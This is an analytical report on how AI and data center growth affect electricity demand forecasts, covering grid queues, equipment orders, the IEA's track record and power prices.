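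According to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026), forecasts by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, imply that the state must more than quadruple its electricity production in six years. ERCOT doesn't expect this to happen and says the influx of data center requests has made the forecasts wrong.

Part of the excess comes from duplicate requests. A developer who wants to build a 1 GW data center may request connections in three places and build wherever power is available first. The queues then contain 3 GW for a 1 GW project, and if the requests go to different grid operators, the operators may not notice the duplication. Other requests are speculative. Someone who controls land can ask for power before finding a tenant or financing, since a site with a grid connection is worth more than one without. Even serious developers tend to request more power than they need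 at first, because they may not be able to get more later. Long waits encourage all of this by making an early place in the queue more valuable.

The IEA says duplicate and speculative requests may also have inflated forecasts at PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region. PJM recently lowered its near-term projections for 2026 while raising its long-term ones. Delays to real projects would produce this pattern, but so would new speculative requests replacing old ones that never led to projects.

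Texas has started to sort its requests. In June, regulators approved a new process for large connections, whose first group of projects is called "Batch Zero". Walton (2026) reports in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas' 'Batch Zero' large-load interconnection* that CenterPoint, a Texas utility, said about 14 GW of projects were likely to qualify. The company expected its total load to grow 50% by the end of 2029. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the state. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that developers who fail to disclose their owners, finances, water needs and effects on the community could lose access to the grid. The requests that remain after this vetting should be much better evidence of future demand than the 438 GW.

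Texas is an extreme case but not the only one. In Alberta, Canada, developers requested 16 GW for data centers, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* warns that data center investment is pushing grids toward their limits. It says that in some of the main growth markets, planned data centers would need more power than today's peak load if companies built them all.

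According to the JRJ article, fewer than 100 large AI projects together need 50 GW, roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom. Running at 75% of full power, they would use about 330 TWh a year. That is close to the increase the IEA projects for all AI-focused data centers between 2025 and 2030, so reaching its projection would require companies to finish nearly all of these sites or build others in their place.

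The IEA reported in February that more than 2,500 GW of projects were waiting in connection queues worldwide. That total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centers, so it doesn't measure future demand. The agency estimated that better use of existing grids and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 GW of these projects connect in the near term.

### Orders for turbines and transformers

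Ordering a gas turbine costs much more than requesting a grid connection, so orders are stronger evidence that somebody intends to build, although it is difficult to tell what the equipment is for. According to the IEA, worldwide turbine orders rose 70% in 2025 to their highest level in 25 years.

US buyers ordered about 54 GW of turbines, a little over 40% of the world total of roughly 130 GW. The IEA traced around a tenth of the US orders, or about 4% of world orders, directly to data centers. Another 24 GW went to US states where data centers use a lot of electricity or are growing fast. Some of those turbines are probably for utilities that expect data center demand, but counting all 24 GW would raise the data center share of world orders to only about 22%.

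Buyers outside the United States raised their turbine orders by a third, mostly for reasons other than data centers. These figures imply that US orders nearly tripled and made up about two-thirds of the worldwide increase. Data centers clearly contributed to the US increase, but orders also rose sharply in states that have few of them. Manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 GW of turbines a year, so customers are also ordering early for fear of shortages.

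Turbines ordered now can take around five years to arrive, so the 2025 orders are evidence about electricity supply around 2030 and have almost no bearing on demand in 2027. After years of weak orders, the largest manufacturers are cautious about how long the boom will last and are mostly expanding production inside existing factories.

Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, take two to three years to arrive. Siemens Energy reported a €42 billion backlog of grid equipment orders, and GE Vernova's electrification backlog grew 30%. Data centers need transformers, but so do solar farms, factories and utilities replacing old equipment. The IEA doesn't say what share of these orders is for data centers, so they are better evidence of growing electricity use in general than of AI's part in it.

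### Power plants built at data centers

Some developers plan to avoid the queue by building power plants at their data centers. Nearly all of these projects are in the United States, and most would burn natural gas. The IEA counts over 100 GW of planned onsite gas capacity worldwide, while Kauf presented slides in June showing only 47 GW planned in the United States. The total evidently depends heavily on which proposals the agency counts.

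Satellite images give a firmer idea of progress. The IEA could follow 63 planned plants with 50 GW of capacity:

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No visible work | nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% |
| Visible structures | 6% | 11% |
| Completed or nearly so | 5% | 5% |

About a fifth of the capacity was in land clearing or construction in February 2026. The share of completed capacity hadn't changed in a year.

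Onsite plants also need spare turbines. A single turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time, while data center operators typically want power at least 99.999% of the time. To supply a 1 GW data center reliably, a developer must install 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. That raises the cost, and because turbines are in short supply, building a plant may take as long as waiting for a grid connection.

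The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas capacity to serve data centers by 2030. After allowing for spare turbines, this would support 9 to 20 GW of demand. At 70% of full power, the load factor the agency uses in its cost estimates, those data centers would consume 55 to 123 TWh a year. Utility sales figures would exclude most of that electricity.

In Tennessee, the largest data center to rely mainly on onsite generation initially used more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines. Its owner scaled them back after a 150-megawatt grid connection became available. If other developers also treat their gas plants as temporary, some electricity use that goes unrecorded at first will later appear in grid figures.

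### Company spending

The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mainly in data centers, and the IEA expected a further 75% rise in 2026, to about $715 billion. Worldwide investment in data centers was $565 billion in 2025, according to the *World Energy Outlook*.

The IEA says advanced AI data centers can cost $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including the computers. At that price, $715 billion would pay for 14 to 18 GW. Epoch AI typically estimates $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, which would give about 24 GW. Running at 75% of full power, this capacity would use about 95 to 155 TWh a year.

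Those figures are probably too high for the companies concerned. Some of the money pays for things other than data centers, and some replaces old servers, which adds less to electricity use than filling a new building. Part of the 75% increase in spending also comes from higher prices, since memory chips cost about ten times as much in early 2026 as in late 2024. Smaller companies' spending would add to the world total, but growth in spending alone still overstates growth in demand.

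### What slows construction

| Requirement | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Building a data center | 1–2 years, sometimes over 3 |
| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| New memory chip factory | about 2 years |

These waits can overlap. A developer that already has a grid connection and has ordered transformers can finish a site in under two years, while one that has done neither may still be waiting for a connection long after the building is ready.

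Memory is probably the tightest limit on AI servers through 2027. The leading AI chip systems of 2023 had less than 150 gigabytes, and those of 2027 should have more than 1,000. They need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much manufacturing capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Manufacturers' stocks of memory fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' supply a year later. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The war in the Middle East has also disrupted supplies of helium, which chip factories use for cooling and can't easily replace.

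Finance could also become a limit. Neo-clouds, data center operators such as CoreWeave, more than doubled in market value between March and October 2025, then lost almost all of the gain by February 2026. The larger companies' shares stopped rising, but those companies still announced much higher spending for 2026, so the change in investor sentiment didn't stop construction.

However, the companies now depend more on borrowing. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that by the third quarter, five of the largest were on course to spend more on investment than their businesses brought in. In August, it concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. A fall in share prices would probably affect 2028 and later more than 2027, since companies have already paid for much of what they will open that year.

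Local opposition also tends to stop projects at an early stage. In the second quarter of 2025, it blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion, which would be a little over 2 GW at the IEA's cost per gigawatt. Some of these projects may go ahead later or elsewhere, so the lasting effect on national demand is likely to be smaller. In China, warnings against overinvestment from senior officials, including the president, led developers to drop many projects.

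### How much electricity a planned gigawatt uses in 2027

A data center announced at 1 GW would use 8.76 TWh of electricity a year if it always drew full power. Its use in 2027 depends on when it opens, how many of its servers are installed, and its load factor, the average power drawn as a share of the maximum.

Large sites usually open in stages. Suppose a developer fills a 1 GW site at a steady rate over 12 months, and the installed equipment has a load factor of 75%. The Electric Power Research Institute found that large cloud companies' sites used that share of their grid capacity on average, while smaller shared sites used 57%.

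| Opening date | Average share of servers installed while open in 2027 | Electricity used in 2027 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 100% | 6.57 |
| January 2027 | 50% | 3.29 |
| July 2027 | 25% | 0.82 |
| October 2027 | 12.5% | 0.21 |
| January 2028 | – | 0 |

If the site opens in July, it would use 8.76 TWh × half a year × 25% × 75%, or 0.82 TWh, that year. This is less than a tenth of the headline figure. Delaying the opening from January to July cuts the year's electricity use by three-quarters, because the site is open for half as long and has fewer servers on average. A developer who installs servers faster would use more, but a delay would still have a large effect.

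A project announced today will use almost no electricity in 2027. The sites that Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Even at the fastest pace, a project that breaks ground in December 2026 would open around the start of 2028.

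Converting gigawatts directly into annual electricity use can be misleading. CenterPoint's 14 GW would use 123 TWh at full power all year, nearly as much as the growth in total US electricity demand that the IEA's forecast implies for 2027. If a tenth of that capacity opened in July 2027 on the schedule above, that tenth would use just over 1 TWh that year.

Memory supply puts a rough upper limit on how much AI servers could add to world electricity demand. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that manufacturers can make enough high-bandwidth memory for about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. If companies installed all of these servers, cooling and other equipment added 20%, and the sites had a load factor of 75%, AI would add about 197 TWh a year. That is at most 18% of the roughly 1,100 TWh of growth in world demand that the IEA forecast implies for 2027. The actual share should be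 well below that, because some new servers will replace old ones and many will run far below their maximum power.

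## Earlier and competing forecasts compared with outcomes

In July 2026 the IEA forecast that global electricity demand would grow 3.6% in 2026, slightly less than the 3.7% it had forecast a year earlier. It still forecasts faster growth than in 2025 because growth that year was weaker than it had expected. Since 2021, the IEA's July forecasts for the following year have missed by about 0.9 percentage points on average, which is more than the 0.6-point acceleration it now forecasts. Its July forecasts for the year in progress have missed by about half as much.

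### How the forecast changed between editions

| Edition | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 3.4% a year | 3.4% a year | 3.4% a year | – |
| July 2024 | 4% | 4% | – | – |
| February 2025 | 4.3%* | 4% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| July 2025 | 4.4%* | 3.3% | 3.7% | – |
| February 2026 | 4.4%* | 3%* | 3.6% a year | 3.6% a year |
| July 2026 | – | 3%* | 3.6% | 3.8% |

Asterisks mark estimates for years that had already ended, and "a year" marks an average over several years. The first two rows come from the IEA's *Global electricity demand rose moderately in 2023* and *Electricity Mid-Year Update* (2024). The February 2025 figure for 2027 is calculated from *Electricity 2025* (Çam, Casanovas and Moloney, 2025), which forecast that demand would rise 12.1% between 2024 and 2027. Growth of 4% in 2025 and 3.8% in 2026 leaves 3.8% for 2027.

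The IEA has lowered its growth forecast for 2026 by a tenth of a percentage point with each midyear or annual edition, and its 2027 forecast is the same as it was in February 2025. Only the figure for 2025 changed much. The IEA does not expect the world to make up the lost growth. Its current figures imply that demand will rise 10.8% from 2024 to 2027 instead of 12.1%, which would leave 2027 demand about 360 TWh lower than the earlier growth rates implied, a difference equal to three-quarters of what all data centers used in 2025.

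The oldest forecast in the table may turn out to be the most accurate. In January 2024, the IEA forecast average growth of 3.4% a year for 2024 to 2026. The average will be 3.5% to 3.7% if growth in 2026 ends up between 3.2%, the rough estimate from metered data, and the IEA's forecast of 3.6%. A fast year and a slow year largely canceled out, which is a reason to put more weight on the average forecast for 2026 and 2027 than on the forecast for each year.

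Both words in the phrase "unprecedented surge" also appeared in the February 2025 edition or its press release. Çam and colleagues wrote in the edition that world consumption would rise by "an unprecedented 3 500 TWh" in three years, and the IEA's press release, *Growth in global electricity demand is set to accelerate* (2025), called the increase a "surge". The words referred to electricity use of every kind, with industry and air conditioning named before data centers. According to the agency's latest figures, the three-year increase is about 3,000 TWh.

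### Where the 2025 forecasts went wrong

| | July 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6.2% | 5.9% a year | 5% | 5.2% |
| India | 6.8% | 6.3% a year | 4% | 1.6% |
| United States | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.3% | about 2% |
| European Union | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.1% | about 1% |
| World | 4% | 4% | 3.3% | 3% |

For China and India, the February 2025 figures are averages for 2025 to 2027.

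The IEA's July 2024 forecast overestimated growth in world electricity demand in 2025 by one percentage point. Multiplying each country's error by its share of world consumption gives a rough breakdown. China accounts for about 0.34 points, India for 0.29, the EU for 0.14 and other countries for the remaining quarter of a point. The forecast for the United States was almost exactly right.

Weather explains much of the IEA's error in forecasting India's demand growth, and weak industry also contributed. The July 2024 forecast assumed normal weather after a very hot year, but cooling degree days in 2025 were more than 7% below 2024. Even in July 2025, two months after the monsoon's early arrival, the agency expected demand to recover enough for 4% growth. Growth also slowed in Southeast Asia, partly because of milder weather.

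The errors for China and the EU had other causes. Chinese industry slowed, but hot weather, especially in October, raised demand and probably helped it slightly exceed the July 2025 forecast. In the EU, the IEA had expected factories to restart after the energy crisis, but industrial demand stayed flat. A cold start to the year and a hot summer offset part of the shortfall. A cold winter, with about 10% more heating degree days than in 2024, also raised American demand somewhat.

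The biggest single revision came in July 2025, when the IEA cut its forecast for 2025 demand growth from 4% to 3.3%, partly citing lower expectations for world economic growth. The economy mattered more than the weather in this revision. The lack of a leap day in 2025 may also have contributed, if the forecasters hadn't allowed for it.

The United States is the one large economy where the IEA's forecasts for 2025 started far too low. In January 2024 the IEA expected growth of 0.9%. By February 2025 it had more than doubled that forecast, an increase that Çam and colleagues attributed largely to data centers. Actual growth was 2%, about 45 TWh more than the January 2024 forecast. The IEA had underestimated the growth of data centers, but because the United States uses 15% of the world's electricity, the error amounted to less than 0.2 percentage points of world growth.

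For 2026, the IEA has since lowered its growth forecasts for China (from 5.7% to 5.5%) and the United States (from 2.2% to 1.8%), and raised those for India (from 6.6% to 7%) and the EU (from 1.5% to about 2%). It lowered the US forecast even though companies greatly increased their spending on data centers over the same period. But it raised its US forecast for 2027, from an implied 1.8% in February 2025 to 3%. The agency may expect more of the new data centers to open later, though it doesn't say so in its summary. It expects China's growth to slow to 5.4% in 2027, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA: Global Electric Power Demand to Rise in 2026 and 2027* (2026).

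### The usual size of the error

The IEA has published a July forecast for the current and following year since 2021, which gives four completed years to check.

| Year | Forecast the previous July | Forecast in July of that year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 2023 | about 2.4% | just under 2% | 2.5% |
| 2024 | 3.3% | 4% | 4.4% |
| 2025 | 4% | 3.3% | 3% |
| Average miss (points) | 0.9 | 0.4 | – |

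Of the three large misses, two were too high and one was too low, so there is no obvious bias. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains part of the 2022 miss, and heatwaves and strong industrial activity explain part of the 2024 miss. Four years is a very small sample, and those years were unusually turbulent, but 2026 is also turbulent, with a war in the Persian Gulf and a strong El Niño.

The forecast of 3.6% for 2026 should be compared with the second column, because more than half the year had passed. An average miss of 0.4 points is smaller than the 0.6-point acceleration, so in July it was reasonable to expect faster growth in 2026 than in 2025, but not to be confident about how much faster. Metered data now suggest world growth of about 3.2%, which would be an average miss of 0.4 points.

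For 2027, the average miss of 0.9 points around the IEA's 3.8% forecast gives a range of 2.9% to 4.7%. The further rise the IEA forecasts, from 3.6% to 3.8%, is far too small to mean much given that range.

Simply guessing 2.6% every year, the average for 2015 to 2023, would have been slightly more accurate than the IEA's forecasts, missing by 0.6 percentage points. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody in 2021 knew the average through 2023, and the constant guess would have been badly wrong about 2024. The IEA was better at predicting the direction of change. In three of the four cases, it correctly predicted whether growth would slow, hold steady or pick up the following year. The exception was 2025, for which it expected another year of 4% growth, but growth fell sharply.

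The IEA also revises its estimates of past growth. It first put world growth in 2023 at 2.2% and later at 2.5%. For the United States in 2024, it raised its estimate from 2% to 2.1% and then, in February 2026, to 2.8%. Its July 2024 forecast of 3% for that year therefore looked clearly too high for more than a year before proving nearly right. If the IEA revised world growth in 2025 up by 0.3 points, as it did for 2023, half of the forecast acceleration would disappear without any change to the 2026 forecast.

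### Why the 2025 total rose by 400 TWh

Between February and July 2026, the IEA raised its figure for world electricity consumption in 2025 from 28,200 to 28,600 TWh. Its only explanation is that the July edition uses updated data for 2025.

Growth in 2025 was 3% in both editions, so the agency must also have raised its total for 2024, from about 27,400 to about 27,800 TWh. It revised 2025 growth slightly upward for China (from 5.1% to 5.2%) and India (from 1.4% to 1.6%), but together those changes add only about 12 TWh. Nearly all of the 400 TWh revision must come from higher consumption figures for earlier years. Perhaps final national statistics replaced estimates, or the agency now counts some use that it previously left out.

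An earlier change of definition moved the totals much more. Çam and colleagues put world demand in 2024 at 29,038 TWh. Five months later the IEA gave 27,400 TWh for the same year, because it had stopped counting the power sector's own electricity use. That removed about 1,640 TWh, more than India uses in a year, but the growth rate for 2024 rose only from 4.3% to 4.4%. The July 2026 summary doesn't mention a new definition.

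The revision causes errors only if readers combine figures from different editions. For example, growth from 28,200 TWh in 2025 (the February 2026 report) to 30,700 TWh in 2027 (the July report) would be 8.9%, whereas the IEA forecasts about 7.5% over those two years. Combining the February 2025 total for 2024 with the latest total for 2025 would make world demand appear to fall. The July forecast for 2027 is also about 400 TWh higher than the February 2026 edition implied, almost entirely because of the higher starting point.

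### Past forecasts of data center electricity

Predictions that computers would overwhelm the power grid predate AI chatbots. In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that half of the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Later that year, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. Huber and Mills had assumed, for example, that a typical PC and its accessories needed 1,000 watts, several times the actual figure. Berkeley Lab later did a fuller inventory and estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2% of US electricity.

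An error that large in estimates of data centers' current electricity use is now very unlikely. Google and Microsoft alone reported using about 79 TWh in their latest years, roughly 16% of the IEA's worldwide estimate for data centers, and Ireland and China publish metered figures. A smaller mistake of the kind Huber and Mills made is still possible, since Berkeley Lab recently halved its assumption about how hard AI servers work when answering users.

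During the 2010s, forecasters who expected data centers' electricity use to grow in line with internet traffic were wrong for a different reason: computing became much more efficient. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, calculated that the world's data centers used 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, although the amount of computing had risen 6.5-fold. Energy per unit of computing must therefore have fallen by about 20% a year, almost fast enough to offset the 26% annual growth in computing.

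That was possible because servers became more efficient, software let one machine do work that had needed several, and companies moved from small server rooms to very large sites that wasted less power on cooling. Masanet and colleagues thought further efficiency gains could absorb the next doubling of computing, but they didn't claim the gains could absorb growth beyond that.

Some of those savings can't be repeated, because Google's data centers already use only 9% more electricity than the computing equipment inside them, and perfect cooling would save at most 8%. Older sites have more room to improve. AI servers are a closer parallel to the 2010s, because they now sit partly idle and companies could get more work out of them. While chips are scarce, though, companies would probably use the extra capacity instead of buying fewer servers.

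#### The 1,000 TWh warning for 2026

In January 2024 the IEA said that data centers could use more than 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2026, up from an estimated 460 TWh in 2022. It now projects that their use will reach 950 TWh in 2030, which would mean about 555 TWh in 2026 if growth is steady.

Much of the gap arises because the January 2024 passage counted cryptocurrency as well as data centers and AI. In July 2024 the IEA put data centers without cryptocurrency at 1% to 1.3% of world demand in 2022, or about 270 to 350 TWh, so cryptocurrency must have made up the other 110 to 190 TWh of the 460. This also explains why the agency's later figure for 2024, 415 TWh, is lower than its older figure for 2022.

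The 1,000 TWh was also the top of a range. The central case in the full January 2024 report was a little over 800 TWh, and in its July update the IEA expected data centers alone to use between 1.5% and 3% of the world's electricity by 2026, or about 445 to 890 TWh of the current world total. The present estimate of 555 TWh is toward the lower end of that range, so the range has held so far, although the 1,000 TWh headline figure was too high. Even with 190 TWh added for cryptocurrency mining, the total is about 745 TWh, somewhat below the January central case.

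News stories mostly repeated the 1,000 TWh figure without the range. They could easily do the same with the high end of the IEA's range for 2035.

Other forecasts from the period were too low. In January 2024 the agency expected data centers to account for more than a third of US demand growth through 2026, and it now estimates that they accounted for around half in 2025. Çam and colleagues reported in early 2025 that Chinese data centers might double their electricity use by 2027, from just over 100 TWh in 2024, or about 26% growth a year. China's metered figures for data services, which cover a narrower group of customers, show a 41% rise in the first ten months of 2026. The record therefore doesn't support dismissing every data center forecast as hype. The worst misses came from wrong assumptions about equipment or from quoting a high case as if it were the expected one.

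### Other forecasts for 2026, 2027 and 2030

National bodies forecast their own countries' demand, and their figures for 2026 can be set beside the IEA's.

| | IEA, July 2026 | Other forecast | Recorded growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 2.2% (EIA) | about 2.0%, January–August |
| China | 5.5% | 5–6% in the second half (China Electricity Council) | 3.7%, January–October |
| India | 7% | 8.5% in the year to March 2027 (ICRA) | 11.7%, April–October |

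The two forecasts for the United States differ by 0.4 percentage points, and recorded growth so far is halfway between them. The two forecasts for China agreed closely, but both were too high, as growth from July to October averaged only about 1.5%. Their agreement was weak evidence that they were right, because both bodies made their forecasts in July using the same data from a strong first half. Neither had any warning of the cool weather and industrial decline that followed.

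The differences between forecasts for India have more to do with when they were published. An earlier forecast reported by Prokerala put growth in the fiscal year to March 2027 at up to 7%, the same as the IEA's figure for the calendar year. The ratings agency ICRA published its 8.5% forecast after months of heat had already raised demand, which made growth easier to predict. Its figure also implies a sharp slowdown over the winter.

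The IEA's growth rates imply that total US electricity demand will rise by about 205 TWh over 2026 and 2027. Berkeley Lab expects data centers alone to add 140 TWh, or more than two-thirds of that. The share would be between a third and two-fifths under the IEA's own data center projections. Both organizations could be right only if all other US electricity use grew by about 65 TWh in those two years, which is possible but would mean slow growth in demand from factories, electric cars and air conditioning.

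The forecasts spread much further apart by 2030.

| Forecast of US data center use in 2030 | Central (TWh) | Range (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2025 | about 425 | – |
| Berkeley Lab, 2026 | 649 | 521–843 |
| Electric Power Research Institute | – | 390–800 |

The Electric Power Research Institute's highest figure is about twice its lowest, a range wide enough to support very different views. Berkeley Lab's forecast has been stable. Its 2024 report projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, and steady growth along its new central path would give about 440 TWh that year, close to the middle of the old range. This stability doesn't show that the forecast is accurate, and part of it comes from offsetting changes, since the new forecast has fewer chips but more power for each one.

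Worldwide forecasts are closer together. The market research firm Gartner projected in November 2025 that data centers would use 980 TWh in 2030, 3% more than the IEA expects. Analysts in this field draw on a small number of estimates of chip and server shipments, so the close match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

Some of the spread comes from uncertainty about the recent past. In July 2024 the IEA found published estimates of data centers' share of US electricity in 2022 that ranged from 1.3% to 4.5%, or about 55 to 195 TWh. For the EU, the estimates ranged from 1.8% to 3.5%. Two forecasters who agreed about future growth could still produce very different forecasts if they started from opposite ends of those ranges.

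The IEA and Berkeley Lab start from almost the same US figure for 2024, so their disagreement is about how many AI servers companies will install. Forecasts built from utilities' and grid operators' plans tend to be higher still, because connection queues include speculative projects.

The past record weakly favors the lower half of the range for 2030. Physical delays have held back many announced projects, and high scenarios for data center demand have usually proved too high. But forecasters also underestimated American demand as recently as 2024. Consumption in 2027 will be better evidence. Berkeley Lab's path implies roughly 370 TWh for US data centers that year, while steady growth toward the IEA's 2030 figure implies about 280 TWh. That difference is large enough that commercial electricity sales and company reports should help show which is closer.

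## Power prices and generation data

The IEA expects solar generation to grow by about 600 TWh in 2026, equal to nearly three-fifths of the year's new electricity demand. Wholesale prices jumped in Europe and Japan in the second quarter, mainly because gas became expensive, and data centers contributed little to the increase. The clearest evidence that data centers raise prices comes from PJM, the largest US grid operator, where they accounted for about 9% of the cost of wholesale power in the first seven months of 2026.

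### Where the extra electricity comes from

The IEA's July update forecasts supply as well as demand:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewables | up more than 8%, passing coal | 37% of all generation, from 33% in 2025 |
| Solar | up about 600 TWh | similar increase |
| Natural gas | about level | rising again |
| Nuclear | rising slowly | up more than 4% |
| Coal | rising | falling |
| Carbon dioxide from power plants | up about 1% | about level |

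The IEA forecasts that world demand will rise by about 1,030 TWh in 2026, and the new solar output would equal about 58% of that increase. Solar output grew by roughly the same amount in 2025, but demand rose by only 830 TWh, so solar's share was about 72%. When demand growth speeds up and solar growth doesn't, other power plants have to supply more. Data centers account for a small part of the demand growth. They are likely to add about 70 TWh in 2026, less than an eighth of the new solar output.

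In February, the IEA expected generation from all renewables to grow by about 1,000 TWh, or 8%, a year through 2030. Those two figures imply that renewables generated roughly 10,600 TWh in 2025, and that all power plants generated about 32,000 TWh, including the electricity they used themselves and what was lost on power lines. At 8% growth, renewables would add about 850 TWh in 2026, but total generation has to rise by around 1,150 TWh to keep up with demand. With gas output flat, coal, nuclear and oil have to supply most of the remaining 300 TWh.

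Nuclear power can't add much generation in 2026 because new reactors are late and others are down for maintenance. In 2027, the IEA expects new reactors in China and India to help raise nuclear output by more than 4%. Nuclear plants supply a little under a tenth of the world's electricity, so this would add a little over 100 TWh.

Sources disagree about when renewables passed coal. The IEA says the two were nearly equal in 2025, but the think tank Ember put renewables ahead that year, according to *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* (Lempriere, 2026). *Fossil generation ‘substituted’ by renewables in 2025 amid electricity tipping point* (Creamer, 2026) reports that the Energy Institute's annual statistical review also put renewables ahead, but Ember helped produce that review, so it isn't independent confirmation. The gap is small relative to the totals,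 and revised statistics could easily reverse the order. The review also found that low-carbon sources met all of the growth in demand in 2025 and that fossil generation fell. The IEA's forecast implies that this won't happen again in 2026, since coal output rises while gas stays level.

Solar panels produce most around midday, but data centers also run all night. In California and South Australia, wholesale prices were negative for about 20% of hours in the first half of 2026, so generators paid to have their electricity taken. In Spain, the share of hours with negative prices rose from 10% to 17%. During June's heatwaves, evening prices in several European markets were $600 per megawatt-hour (MWh) above midday prices. Without batteries or customers who can shift their use, 600 TWh of new solar output replaces less than 600 TWh of coal and gas generation.

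### The loss of gas through the Strait of Hormuz

Gas prices in Asia and Europe rose sharply after the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz temporarily cut off nearly 20% of the world's LNG supply. New export plants, particularly in North America, made up some of the loss.

Expensive gas raises the price of all electricity in most wholesale markets, where generators sell to utilities and other large buyers. Grid operators use the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant they need in a given hour, often a gas plant, sets the price that every generator receives. A gas plant that turns half its fuel's energy into electricity burns 2 MWh of gas for each MWh it sells, so a $10 rise in the price of a MWh of gas adds $20 to the cost of each MWh of electricity. When that plant sets the price, buyers pay the extra $20 per MWh for wind and nuclear power too.

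| | Average wholesale price, second quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|
| European Union | up more than 30% |
| Japan | up more than 30% |
| India | up less than 10% |
| United States | about the same |
| Australia | down about 45% |

The pattern follows how much each country depends on imported gas. India uses little LNG to generate electricity, and the United States produces its own gas. In Australia, strong renewable output and new batteries reduced the need for gas plants at peak times. Poorer importers such as Pakistan and Bangladesh cut their electricity use.

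The price changes don't match the growth in data centers. In its April report, the IEA estimated that data centers' electricity use rose by 41 TWh in the United States in 2025 and by only 4 TWh in Europe, yet it was European prices that jumped. Data centers may still have had a smaller effect, since this is only one quarter and a gas shock dominated it. US prices were also already high. The IEA found that in the first half of 2025 they were 30–40% above a year earlier, largely because of gas.

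The shock also changed the emissions forecast. In July 2025 the IEA expected power plants' carbon dioxide emissions to fall slightly in 2026. It now expects them to rise by about 1%. Several Asian and European countries switched from gas to coal, which emits roughly twice as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity. Weather also increased the use of coal and oil plants in the first half of the year.

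The 1% rise may prove too high. If world demand grows by 3.2% in 2026, as the metered data suggest, power plants will need to generate about 130 TWh less than the IEA assumed. Much of the shortfall is in China, where coal is the main fuel.

### How a data center can raise or lower other customers' prices

Many of a grid's costs barely change with the amount of electricity it delivers, because the owners of plants and lines have to recover what they spent building them. The IEA puts these capital costs at around 40–60% of the total. New customers can lower everyone else's bills if they help pay for equipment that would otherwise stand idle, but they can raise bills if the grid needs more plants and lines to serve them.

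Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed cost. A data center then adds 1 TWh of sales:

| New fixed costs per year | Total fixed costs | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 billion | 9.1 cents |
| $100 million | $1.1 billion | 10.0 cents |
| $200 million | $1.2 billion | 10.9 cents |

The average equipment cost per kilowatt-hour falls as long as new equipment costs less per kilowatt-hour of new sales than old equipment costs per kilowatt-hour of old sales. This average excludes the price of the energy itself, which extra demand tends to raise in the short run because more expensive plants have to run.

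Data centers use the grid more steadily than homes do, which should help hold down prices. Their average draw is typically 75–90% of their peak. But they often reserve much more capacity than they use, especially while they are filling up with servers, so a utility may build lines for load that arrives years later or never. They also open faster than new power plants and transmission lines, so prices can stay high until supply catches up.

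How regulators divide the costs also matters. From January 2027, Virginia will put customers that draw more than 25 megawatts and have load factors above 75% in a separate rate class with minimum charges and exit fees. Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centers above 5 megawatts about twice what large customers pay now. Regulators or utilities in 24 US states have approved or proposed some protections, but the IEA found few states with laws requiring data centers to cover their full costs.

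### Comparisons across states and countries

The IEA compared changes in inflation-adjusted retail electricity prices with changes in electricity demand from 2019 to 2024 in US states, EU countries, Japan, Korea and Singapore. It averaged residential and industrial prices, weighted by how much electricity each group used. The relationship between price and demand changes was weak. In the EU, prices often rose where demand was flat or falling, and US states with faster demand growth generally didn't have larger price increases.

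*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and Barbose, 2025), a peer-reviewed Berkeley Lab study, compared price trends across states and then used regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding others constant. According to Energy Central's summary, US retail prices rose about 23% from 2019 to 2024, much of it in line with inflation, and they rose fastest in states where customers' use was shrinking. Rooftop solar was part of the reason, because households with panels buy less from the utility, which then has to recover its fixed costs from smaller sales.

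*Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase in US retail electricity prices from 2019 to 2025 at 29% before adjusting for inflation. After adjustment, the increase was 3%, according to *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, a slide deck by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle. The slides attribute most of the recent growth in costs to transmission and distribution lines, and describe additional supply as relatively cheap, with PJM as an exception. They also report that load growth in a state has historically coincided with falling prices.

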